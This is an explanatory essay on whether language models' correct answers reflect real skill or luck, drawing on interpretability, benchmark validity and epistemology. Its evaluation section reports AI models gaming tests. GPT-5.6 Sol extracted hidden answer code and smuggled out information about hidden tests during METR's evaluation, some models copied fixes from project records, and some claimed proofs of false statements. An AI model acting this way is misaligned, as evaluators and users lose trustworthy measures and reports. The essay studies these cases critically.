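# Does a language model's success show how it works? Telling skill from luck

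## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer exam questions, write software and do arithmetic. Researchers mostly judge a model by testing it, and they take a high score as a sign that it can do the task. That inference is open to doubt, because a right answer can come from a procedure suited to the task, a shortcut that happens to fit the test, memory or chance. Philosophers have long studied the same problem in humans, in terms of skill and luck. Language models offer an extra source of evidence, because researchers can measure or change what happens inside them.

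Take the sum 36 + 59. A model that answers 95 could have reached it by at least four routes:

- A fortunate random draw. The program picks a two-digit number without regard to the question. There are ninety of them, so it prints 95 about once in ninety runs.
- A memorised string. The characters "36 + 59 = 95" stood somewhere in the text that the model learned from, and the model reproduces the ending.
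- Several partial rules. One rule gives a rough size, say about 92. Another gives the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Neither rule yields the answer alone, but numbers ending in 5 lie ten apart, so any estimate within four of the true sum picks out 95.
- Column addition. Six and nine make fifteen, so write 5 and carry 1; three, five and the carried 1 make nine.

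The output is the same in all four cases, so someone who sees only the output cannot tell which route produced it. Real models take different routes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found partial rules of roughly this kind inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small specialised models that work digit by digit.

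### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(token_i | token_1, ..., token_{i−1}). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which most of the probability might go to "be".

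The computation runs through a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes on the resulting number, called an activation. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations depend on the prompt. So whatever a model has learned about arithmetic is stored in its weights, and how it handles 36 + 59 shows up in its activations.

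A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. It compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes models as learning their own strategies, which are "inscrutable" to their developers. A memorised string, a set of partial rules and column addition would each reduce the error on sums in the training text, so the training objective alone does not determine which of them a model learns.

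To turn the probabilities into a visible answer, the program chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It often chooses by sampling, a random draw weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example, though only from one person's test of one sum. Asked for the remainder when 1025 is divided by 57, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave 53% of the probability to 59 and 46% to 58. The right answer is 56, and 59 cannot be a remainder because it is larger than 57. If one of those two numbers had been correct, the model would have answered correctly in about half of its runs, and a single correct run would not have shown how likely a wrong answer was.

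### What counts as a mechanism

The standard account of mechanisms comes from the philosophy of biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end state. Its first example explains how a signal passes between two nerve cells by describing the sequence of steps. The sending cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the receiving cell, changing its voltage.

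Column addition on paper fits the definition well. The digits and the carried 1 are the entities; adding a column and carrying are the activities. Their organisation matters too, because someone who works from left to right writes 8 for the tens before reaching the carry, and ends with 85 unless they go back and correct it. Machamer and colleagues also ask that a complete description have no gaps between its stages. If we say only that the digits go into a language model, something happens in the middle layers and 95 comes out, we leave a gap at the stage we wanted to understand.

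*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the word entered the study of neural networks. Researchers on language processing had occasionally used "mechanism" for the algorithm inside a model. Chris Olah then coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output. The term first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020, and its use has since spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses, from a loose one that covers all interpretability research to a strict one that requires a causal account of what happens between input and output. Only the strict use keeps what made the biologists' notion of mechanism explanatory.

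Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend borrowing methods from biology. Training leaves a network with structure that no programmer specified, so they propose studying it much as physiologists study an organism. Researchers would break a behaviour into sub-functions, find the parts that perform them, and interfere with those parts.

### The trivial claim and the contested claim

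It is easy to confuse the claim that some internal process produced an answer with the claim that a task-relevant mechanism produced it. The first claim is true of any program, including one that prints random numbers. A task-relevant mechanism uses the features that determine whether the answer is correct. For a sum, those features are the values of the two numbers. The disagreement about language models is, or should be, about the second claim.

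The word "mechanism" is loose, which adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" definition that many philosophers now accept: parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. The definition doesn't require regular behaviour, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once, and its terms can be read loosely or strictly. On a loose reading, even the random draw has a mechanism, made up of a number generator and an instruction to print. Specifying the phenomenon resolves the confusion, since every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a truism the same entry includes. The number generator completely explains why the program printed 95 just now. It can't explain how the program gives the right sum for pairs of two-digit numbers, because the program doesn't do that.

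People on both sides of the debate misuse the trivial claim. An enthusiast may reason that something inside the model produced 95, so the model must contain an adding mechanism. A sceptic may reason that the model only multiplies matrices and predicts tokens, so it cannot be adding. Neither conclusion follows, because both descriptions would be true however the model reached 95. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the sceptic's mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". They point out that one could in principle write out a whole model as a single mathematical function and still not explain why it behaves as it does in a given case.

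Of the four routes, column addition is task-relevant and the random draw is not. The other two are harder to classify. A memorised string does respond to both numbers, in the sense that a different pair would call up a different string, but the link between 36, 59 and 95 comes only from the training text. If the text had repeated a misprint often enough, the model would answer 96. The partial rules use the sizes and final digits of the two numbers, which both affect the sum. Whether this counts as adding, or as a good approximation of it for small numbers, depends partly on how strict a standard one applies.

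### Levels of description, competence and performance

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr, who studied vision and the brain, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: what it computes, which algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can compute the same thing using different algorithms and hardware. Suppose three language models run on identical chips. One has memorised every sum of two-digit numbers, another applies partial rules that never fail in that range, and the third does column addition. For two-digit sums, they compute the same thing and differ only in their algorithms. Test scores bear directly on what a system computes, but the contested claim is about its algorithm. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers who first spoke of "mechanisms" in language models meant the algorithmic level. *Explanation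 in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* finds that the field has no clear account of how its kinds of explanation differ, and proposes level of organisation as one of four axes for sorting them.

The other distinction, between competence and performance, comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky made it famous in 1965. Competence is the underlying capacity to do a task, and performance is what a system does on a particular occasion and under particular conditions. For example, a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will complete "The keys" with "are" and do well on most simple sentences, but it will wrongly complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". The model did well on the simple sentences by using a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a certain set of inputs by relying on features (here, the noun's nearness to the verb) that do not make those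 answers right.

Sceptics about language models usually invoke the distinction to discount a success. Millière and Buckner stress in their 2024 paper that it also applies to failures. A person who can add may make a mistake when tired or interrupted, and nobody concludes that they can't add. Likewise, a model might put 90% of the probability on the right sum and still print a wrong one in a tenth of its runs, simply because its output is sampled. But anyone who blames a failure on distraction, or on how the question was worded, has to show that this factor was present and caused the failure. Otherwise no failure could count against a claim of competence. Millière and Buckner add that psychologists and linguists often neglect to show this even for humans.

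### Tools for looking inside

If a model's behaviour doesn't settle which algorithm it uses, one can try to examine the algorithm itself. Most of the tools for this rely on an interventionist view of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. Four terms recur.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to recovering a word from the ripples left by block letters thrown into a pond.

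Ablation means removing or neutralising a component of a model, or a piece of information in it, to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing a model's information about singular and plural impaired its verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

Activation patching replaces a model's activations in one run with activations from another run to test what the activations cause. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the activity for "Texas" and inserted the activity for "California" from a prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

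A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the usual standard is that the subset should closely reproduce the full model's performance on that narrow task.

### Why the route matters

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A complete memorised table, good partial rules and column addition would all earn full marks on any test drawn from them, so the scores could not show which method a model used. The methods give different results on a longer sum such as 3,648 + 5,971. The table has no entry for it, and a table for all four-digit pairs would need 81 million. The last-digit rule still gives 9, but a size estimate with the same percentage error as before now leaves about eighty candidates that end in 9. Extra rules for the middle digits could help, but only on the sums they cover. Column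 addition needs only two more columns to reach 9,619.

Something similar happened with CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. Kästner and Crook recount how researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. Learning that the label influenced the result would not have helped much, because it would not explain why the model classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these units made the mistake easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

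## What counts as success

Arithmetic fixes the right answer to 36 + 59, but for most other tasks someone has to decide what counts as right. Whoever sets a test needs a success criterion, a rule that scores each output as a success or a failure. They have to decide which outputs pass, whether the model may reach them by any method, and whether they are testing the model alone or together with the software around it. People who read the score then decide which ability it shows. Each of these choices can change the result a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

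### Which outputs count

Code seems easy to score because one can run it and see whether it works. SWE-bench, a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) released in 2023, tests models on real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

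Some of the remaining tests still failed good repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

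OpenAI audited only some of the 500 tasks, and these percentages apply only to those. About 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so its audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept bad work.

A faulty scorer can also favour one kind of model over another. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which matches the project's published release notes. A programmer who had never seen those notes would have had little reason to add the parameter. On the hidden tests for a task like this, a model that remembers the project's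 history would score higher than a better programmer who doesn't.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. A separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Unlike the faults described above, some of these let an incomplete repair pass because the tests check too little. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

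The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. We can't tell from the total whether those passes came from lax tests, remembered code or lucky guesses at what the tests required.

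### Which routes are allowed

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro by then. The firm had found models copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A programmer at work may well look there, and nobody would object if the bug got fixed, but a copied solution doesn't show that a model can write the repair itself, which is what the test is meant to measure.

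METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, met a more extreme case in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then works out the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing this with how long the model itself runs.

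GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate of the time horizon then depended on what it did with those attempts:

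| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures seems fair, because a model that reads the answer has not done the task. But the model might sometimes have been able to do the task honestly, and if so, 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with many hours of engineering that it skipped. Finding the exploit took some ability, but not the ability METR set out to measure. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which they won't be if the model cheats mostly where honest work is hardest. Leaving them out also left METR with no data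 on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far above the range in which it trusts its tasks. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may depend partly on how the test is written.

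### Results and arguments

A mathematics test can score the final answer or the argument for it. Many benchmarks score only the answer, because a computer can check it. By early 2025 the leading models did about as well as top human competitors on contests scored this way. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Two judges per problem, all with experience of national olympiad teams, marked each proof out of seven, for a maximum total of 42 points. The best model averaged 12.6, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less.

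The judges noticed that models would spot a pattern in a few small cases and assert that it held in every case, which helps explain the gap. This is a reasonable way to find a number and would often earn full marks on a test of final answers, but it isn't a proof. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human competitors usually know when they haven't.

Scoring only the final answer can also be too harsh. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then gave just the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single, clearly marked answer. A scorer that compared only final answers would have missed the correct part of the work.

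Arguments need a competent grader, and in 2025 most models graded them poorly. Human judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. Another model, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a May 2026 account of the MathArena testing platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad, while the best earlier model scored just under 5% on the 2025 olympiad. Petrov and colleagues give a higher 2025 figure, about 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rise is very large from either one. The lower figure probably comes from their first round of grading, before they added Gemini. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that a DeepSeek model with additional software scored 86% on the Putnam, an undergraduate proof competition, which would place it among the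 top three human entrants. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on questions drawn from recent research papers, where only the final answer was graded. Automated grading had improved too, and agreed with human graders on almost every olympiad solution.

An olympiad score doesn't show what a model does when no proof exists. The MathArena researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the falsehood or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the olympiad, passed only 38% and claimed to prove the false statement in the remaining cases. Both the olympiad score and the pass rate on false statements matter to someone who wants to use a model's proofs without checking them.

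Even when a grader checks every step of a proof, the grade covers only the model's output. The grader can see that each step follows from the one before, but not whether the model derived the steps or recalled them from a similar proof. The text a model writes before answering may or may not show how it reached the answer. That is a separate question, and answering it requires evidence from inside the model.

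### When the result is enough

For some purposes, it does not matter how a model reached its answer. A proof is correct if its steps follow, so if a reliable checker accepts a model's proof, a mathematician can use it without asking whether the model reasoned, remembered or guessed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes a similar view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He thinks it more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is more sceptical about AI reasoning, grants that AlphaFold is a precedent. It predicts protein structures from statistical associations that nobody fully understands, and the predictions seem to work.

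This argument depends on the checker. The strictest checkers are programs such as Lean, which verifies proofs written in a formal language. Lean establishes that a proof supports the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A human expert therefore checked each translation into Lean for MathArena's Lean problems, and additional software prevented models from changing the statement's meaning. GPT-5.5 completed 17% of those problems. For many research questions, it could give an answer in ordinary mathematical prose but not a proof that Lean would accept.

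Most uses of language models have no such checker. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract they haven't read, or for the likely cause of a symptom, can't run the reply through a program that verifies it. They have to rely on the model's earlier successes with similar questions, which support the new answer only if whatever produced them will also work on the new question. This is why Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason." The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a checked result can be accepted without knowing how the model succeeds, and some view of that is needed only to trust an unchecked one.

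### Whose success it is

On one day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need.

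The difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when the history grows too long.

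The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off, but 62.7% in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum setting, and the Standard run cost more.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. It scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

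It isn't obvious which harness gives the true score. OpenAI argues for the one that resembles its products, since it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. It also has a commercial interest in the higher number. ARC Prize uses a common interface to compare companies consistently, and believes that a future generally intelligent system should manage with that interface. It treats a model's performance with its maker's own features as a separate question, and now reports both figures. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

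How much of the credit belongs to a harness also depends on what it does. The Provider Adapter contains no solutions to the games. It lets the model keep and reuse its own work, much as paper does for someone adding long numbers, so it seems fair to call the result mostly the model's. A harness that tests candidate answers and returns the bad ones contributes more. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which Quanta Magazine mentions, uses Lean this way. When such a system produces a correct proof, its score is the same whether the model proposed a good idea or merely enough ideas for Lean to find a good one among them.

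### Which ability the score stands for

People usually use benchmarks to learn whether a model can do something like reason or write software, but nobody can observe such an ability directly. Psychologists call an unobservable attribute like this a construct, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of AI systems. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

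Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as their worked example. Its makers present it as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning and score it by whether the final number matches. A model must also read the problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training text, so a right answer may not come from reasoning either. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that the claim that it tests "logical reasoning" needs more support.

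A score can fail to measure its construct in two main ways, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test covers only part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of contests that forbid calculators. Contest writers choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score gives little evidence about sums with large or awkward numbers, where partial rules for addition would fail. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the ability affects the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a particular output format, so a model can lose points for formatting even when its answer is right.

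Comparing benchmarks can reveal such problems. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different abilities often agreed as closely as those for the same ability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so a model that has only become better at reasoning might appear less biased.

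Valid benchmarks could also produce the capability result. If newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, tests of separate abilities will still rank them alike. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor pattern of agreement as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up on the most ambitious construct, intelligence. They compared models' scores on two earlier ARC-AGI tests with people's preferences among the models' replies, and found that the two often diverged. They propose measuring generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

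E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. The formula assumes no hidden trait behind the scores. Dhar and colleagues point out that an average is not enough, because two models may have the same average even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they also look at how success declines as tasks get harder. Their proposal makes the choice of ability more explicit, but somebody still has to choose Q. The same two models could rank in one order if Q favors programming tasks and in the opposite order if it favors medical questions.

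### What a claim of success should state

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks researchers to state four things before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability: how the score should be interpreted, which population it covers, how they ran the test, and what decision the score will inform. The cases above suggest that they should also state the scoring rule, any known faults in it, and how they treated forbidden routes. Readers also need the number of attempts and the margin of error, because they can't rule out chance without them.

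"GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out the test conditions. Astra got that score on the semi-private games, at its high reasoning setting and in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, under a rule that compares its number of actions with that of human players. The claim about ability should be equally specific. The result is good evidence that this combination of model and software can learn the rules of small, predictable puzzle worlds without instructions. ARC Prize calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

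## What makes a success skill rather than luck

Even when a language model's answer is right, we can ask whether the model reached it by skill. Philosophers have asked this about people since at least Plato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts one of his dialogues, in which Socrates describes a jury that reaches the true verdict only because a clever speaker swayed it or because it trusted hearsay. Socrates uses the case to show that a true belief isn't always knowledge. Philosophers widely agree that luck is incompatible with knowledge, but they disagree about what luck is. This matters for language models because a memorised answer or a shortcut counts as luck on some accounts and not on others.

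### Ryle's marksman

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) asks whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye did so by luck or skill. One shot isn't enough to tell, since a beginner might hit the same spot by accident. Ryle therefore looks at what else the soldier can do. A skilled soldier can hit the bull's-eye or come close again, even if the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will probably get closer to the centre. He checks his breathing before he fires, and he can tell the man beside him how to allow for the wind. Ryle also considers the soldier's past record and his explanations or excuses. No single clue is decisive, but Ryle thinks a modest number of varied performances are usually enough to establish the answer beyond reasonable doubt.

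Ryle treats chess in the same way. A drunk player happens to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or ignore the position, and if he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same situation. It is further evidence of luck if he wouldn't applaud the same move by another player, or can't describe the threat to his king.

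Most of these clues have a rough counterpart for a model. Suppose that a model has just answered 95 to 36 + 59.

| Ryle's clue | A test for the model |
|---|---|
| The soldier hits again | Run the same prompt many times |
| The wind strengthens | Reword the question, or put irrelevant text around it |
| The range alters | Ask for longer sums |
| The target moves | Change 36 to 37, so that the right answer becomes 96 |
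| After a miss, his shots creep nearer | Tell the model that an answer was wrong and see whether its next attempts are closer |
| He checks his breathing | See whether the model takes useful precautions, such as writing down the carry |
| He advises his neighbour | Ask how to do the sum, and what would change if the 6 were a 7 |
| The player would applaud a good move | Give the model other people's sums to mark, some of them wrong |
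| His past record | Look at its results on earlier sums |

Some of these tests are weaker for a model than for a soldier. A soldier who gives good advice about the wind has probably learned it by shooting. A model may have read thousands of explanations of column addition and could repeat one without using the method. Improvement after a miss is also hard to interpret. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the feedback in the prompt. A model told "too high" or "too low" often enough could reach any number without adding. Moving the target, by changing the numbers to be added, is more informative because a model that merely repeats 95 will fail.

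When a model fails one of these tests, what the failure shows depends on which kind of condition changed. *Thinking What One is Doing* (Turman, 2021) develops Ryle's view with the example of a baker. Deep pans and high altitudes change the baking time, but a baker whose method includes checking the cake with a skewer can cope with both. If the baker forgets ingredients unless he has had two cups of coffee, the coffee is only a condition for carrying out the method. In the same way, a model that goes wrong on longer sums may have a method that doesn't extend to them, while a model that goes wrong when the layout changes may have a good method that it fails to apply.

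Turman also argues that a novice who succeeds only in easy conditions is doing something different from the expert, not the same thing over a smaller range. If that is right, partial rules that work for two-digit sums are a different method from column addition rather than a limited version of it.

Ryle took skill to be a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, rather than a hidden event behind the performance. Brittleness consists in what the glass would do if something struck it. On this view, we establish a skill by testing what the soldier or the model would do in other conditions. Looking inside might explain the skill, but it wouldn't replace those tests.

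### Success because of competence

Skilled people can be lucky too. Ryle's question had two halves, whether the soldier has the skill and whether he used it for this shot, and the philosopher Ernest Sosa built a theory around the connection between them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations*, a review of Sosa's book of that name, sets out the three assessments that he makes of an archer's shot:

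- The shot is accurate if it hits the target.
- It is adroit if it manifests the archer's competence.
- It is apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. An archer shoots skilfully, but an unexpected gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target. The hit depends too much on the wind to be apt. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa calls an attempt apt if and only if its success "manifests the agent's pertinent competence".

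Sampling could affect a model as the wind affects the archer. Suppose a model reliably adds column by column and writes out its working. On one run of 36 + 59, the random draw picks an unlikely token, and the model writes that there is nothing to carry, which should lead to 85. Then a second unlikely draw puts 9 in the tens column instead of 8, so the answer is 95. The model is good at addition, but it got this answer right only because two slips cancelled out.

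A test score measures how often a model's answers are correct. Repeated testing can show that a model usually performs competently, which makes it likely that any given success came from skill, but it can't show that a particular one did. For most purposes, that likelihood is enough. If a model gets 99 sums in 100 right, very few of the right answers will be the result of two mistakes that happened to cancel out.

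In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applies Sosa's distinction to a language model. The model suggested ways to make programs run faster and explained why each should work. About 72% of its suggestions succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations were right. In one case it predicted that a change would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, and the rate of cache misses barely changed. Chacón Sartori concludes that successes like this are accurate without being apt.

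A model's wrong explanation of its success doesn't show that the success was luck. Chacón Sartori suggests that the model did well because it had absorbed sound rules of thumb from its training text. If so, its success came from a competence that it described wrongly. Ryle mentions people with a similar gap, such as the wit who makes good jokes but can't give a recipe for them. As Chacón Sartori also argues, the mistaken explanations do count against the claim that the model understood why its suggestions worked.

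In a second task, adjusting the settings used to train a neural network, the pattern reversed. The model's explanations were right 90% of the time and its actions succeeded 60% of the time. The experiments cover only two tasks, but they are a reason to give a model's explanations less weight than Ryle gave the soldier's.

### Success that could easily have been failure

In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Duncan Pritchard argues that our judgments about knowledge rest on two separate intuitions, that knowledge comes from ability and that it excludes luck. He analyses luck by asking what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. In *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, Stoutenburg states this idea in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. On this modal account, an event is lucky if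 it happens in the actual world but in no more than half of the relevant nearby worlds.

The archer's hit is lucky by this standard, because the arrow would have missed without the second gust. A right answer from a program that prints random two-digit numbers is also lucky, because the program would have printed a different number in almost every nearby world.

The account has a more surprising implication for a case that Alvin Goldman made famous. Henry doesn't know that the county he is driving through is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." He is right, his eyesight is good, and the barn caused his belief in the normal way. But he would have been wrong if he had looked at one of the façades instead.

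Henry was lucky on the modal account, but this is harder to say on Sosa's account, because Henry seems to be right through competent use of his eyes, just as a good archer hits the target through competent shooting. Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Sosa's theory fails to handle the case acceptably. Pritchard responds by distinguishing two places where luck can enter. The gusts come between the archer's ability and the hit, whereas Henry's luck lies in his surroundings, which make error easy even though nothing comes between his ability and his true belief. Pritchard accepts that Henry's success comes from ability but denies that he knows he is looking at a barn. He therefore requires knowledge to meet two conditions, one about ability and one about luck.

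A chatbot with a search tool can be in Henry's position. Suppose it opens one page about a medicine and correctly reports the dose printed there. That page happens to be accurate, but the other twenty pages in the search results repeat an old misprint, and the chatbot could just as easily have opened one of those. Its answer is good evidence that it can read a page but poor evidence that it can find the correct dose. Someone who relies on it for medical information needs the second ability, which a test using only accurate pages would not measure.

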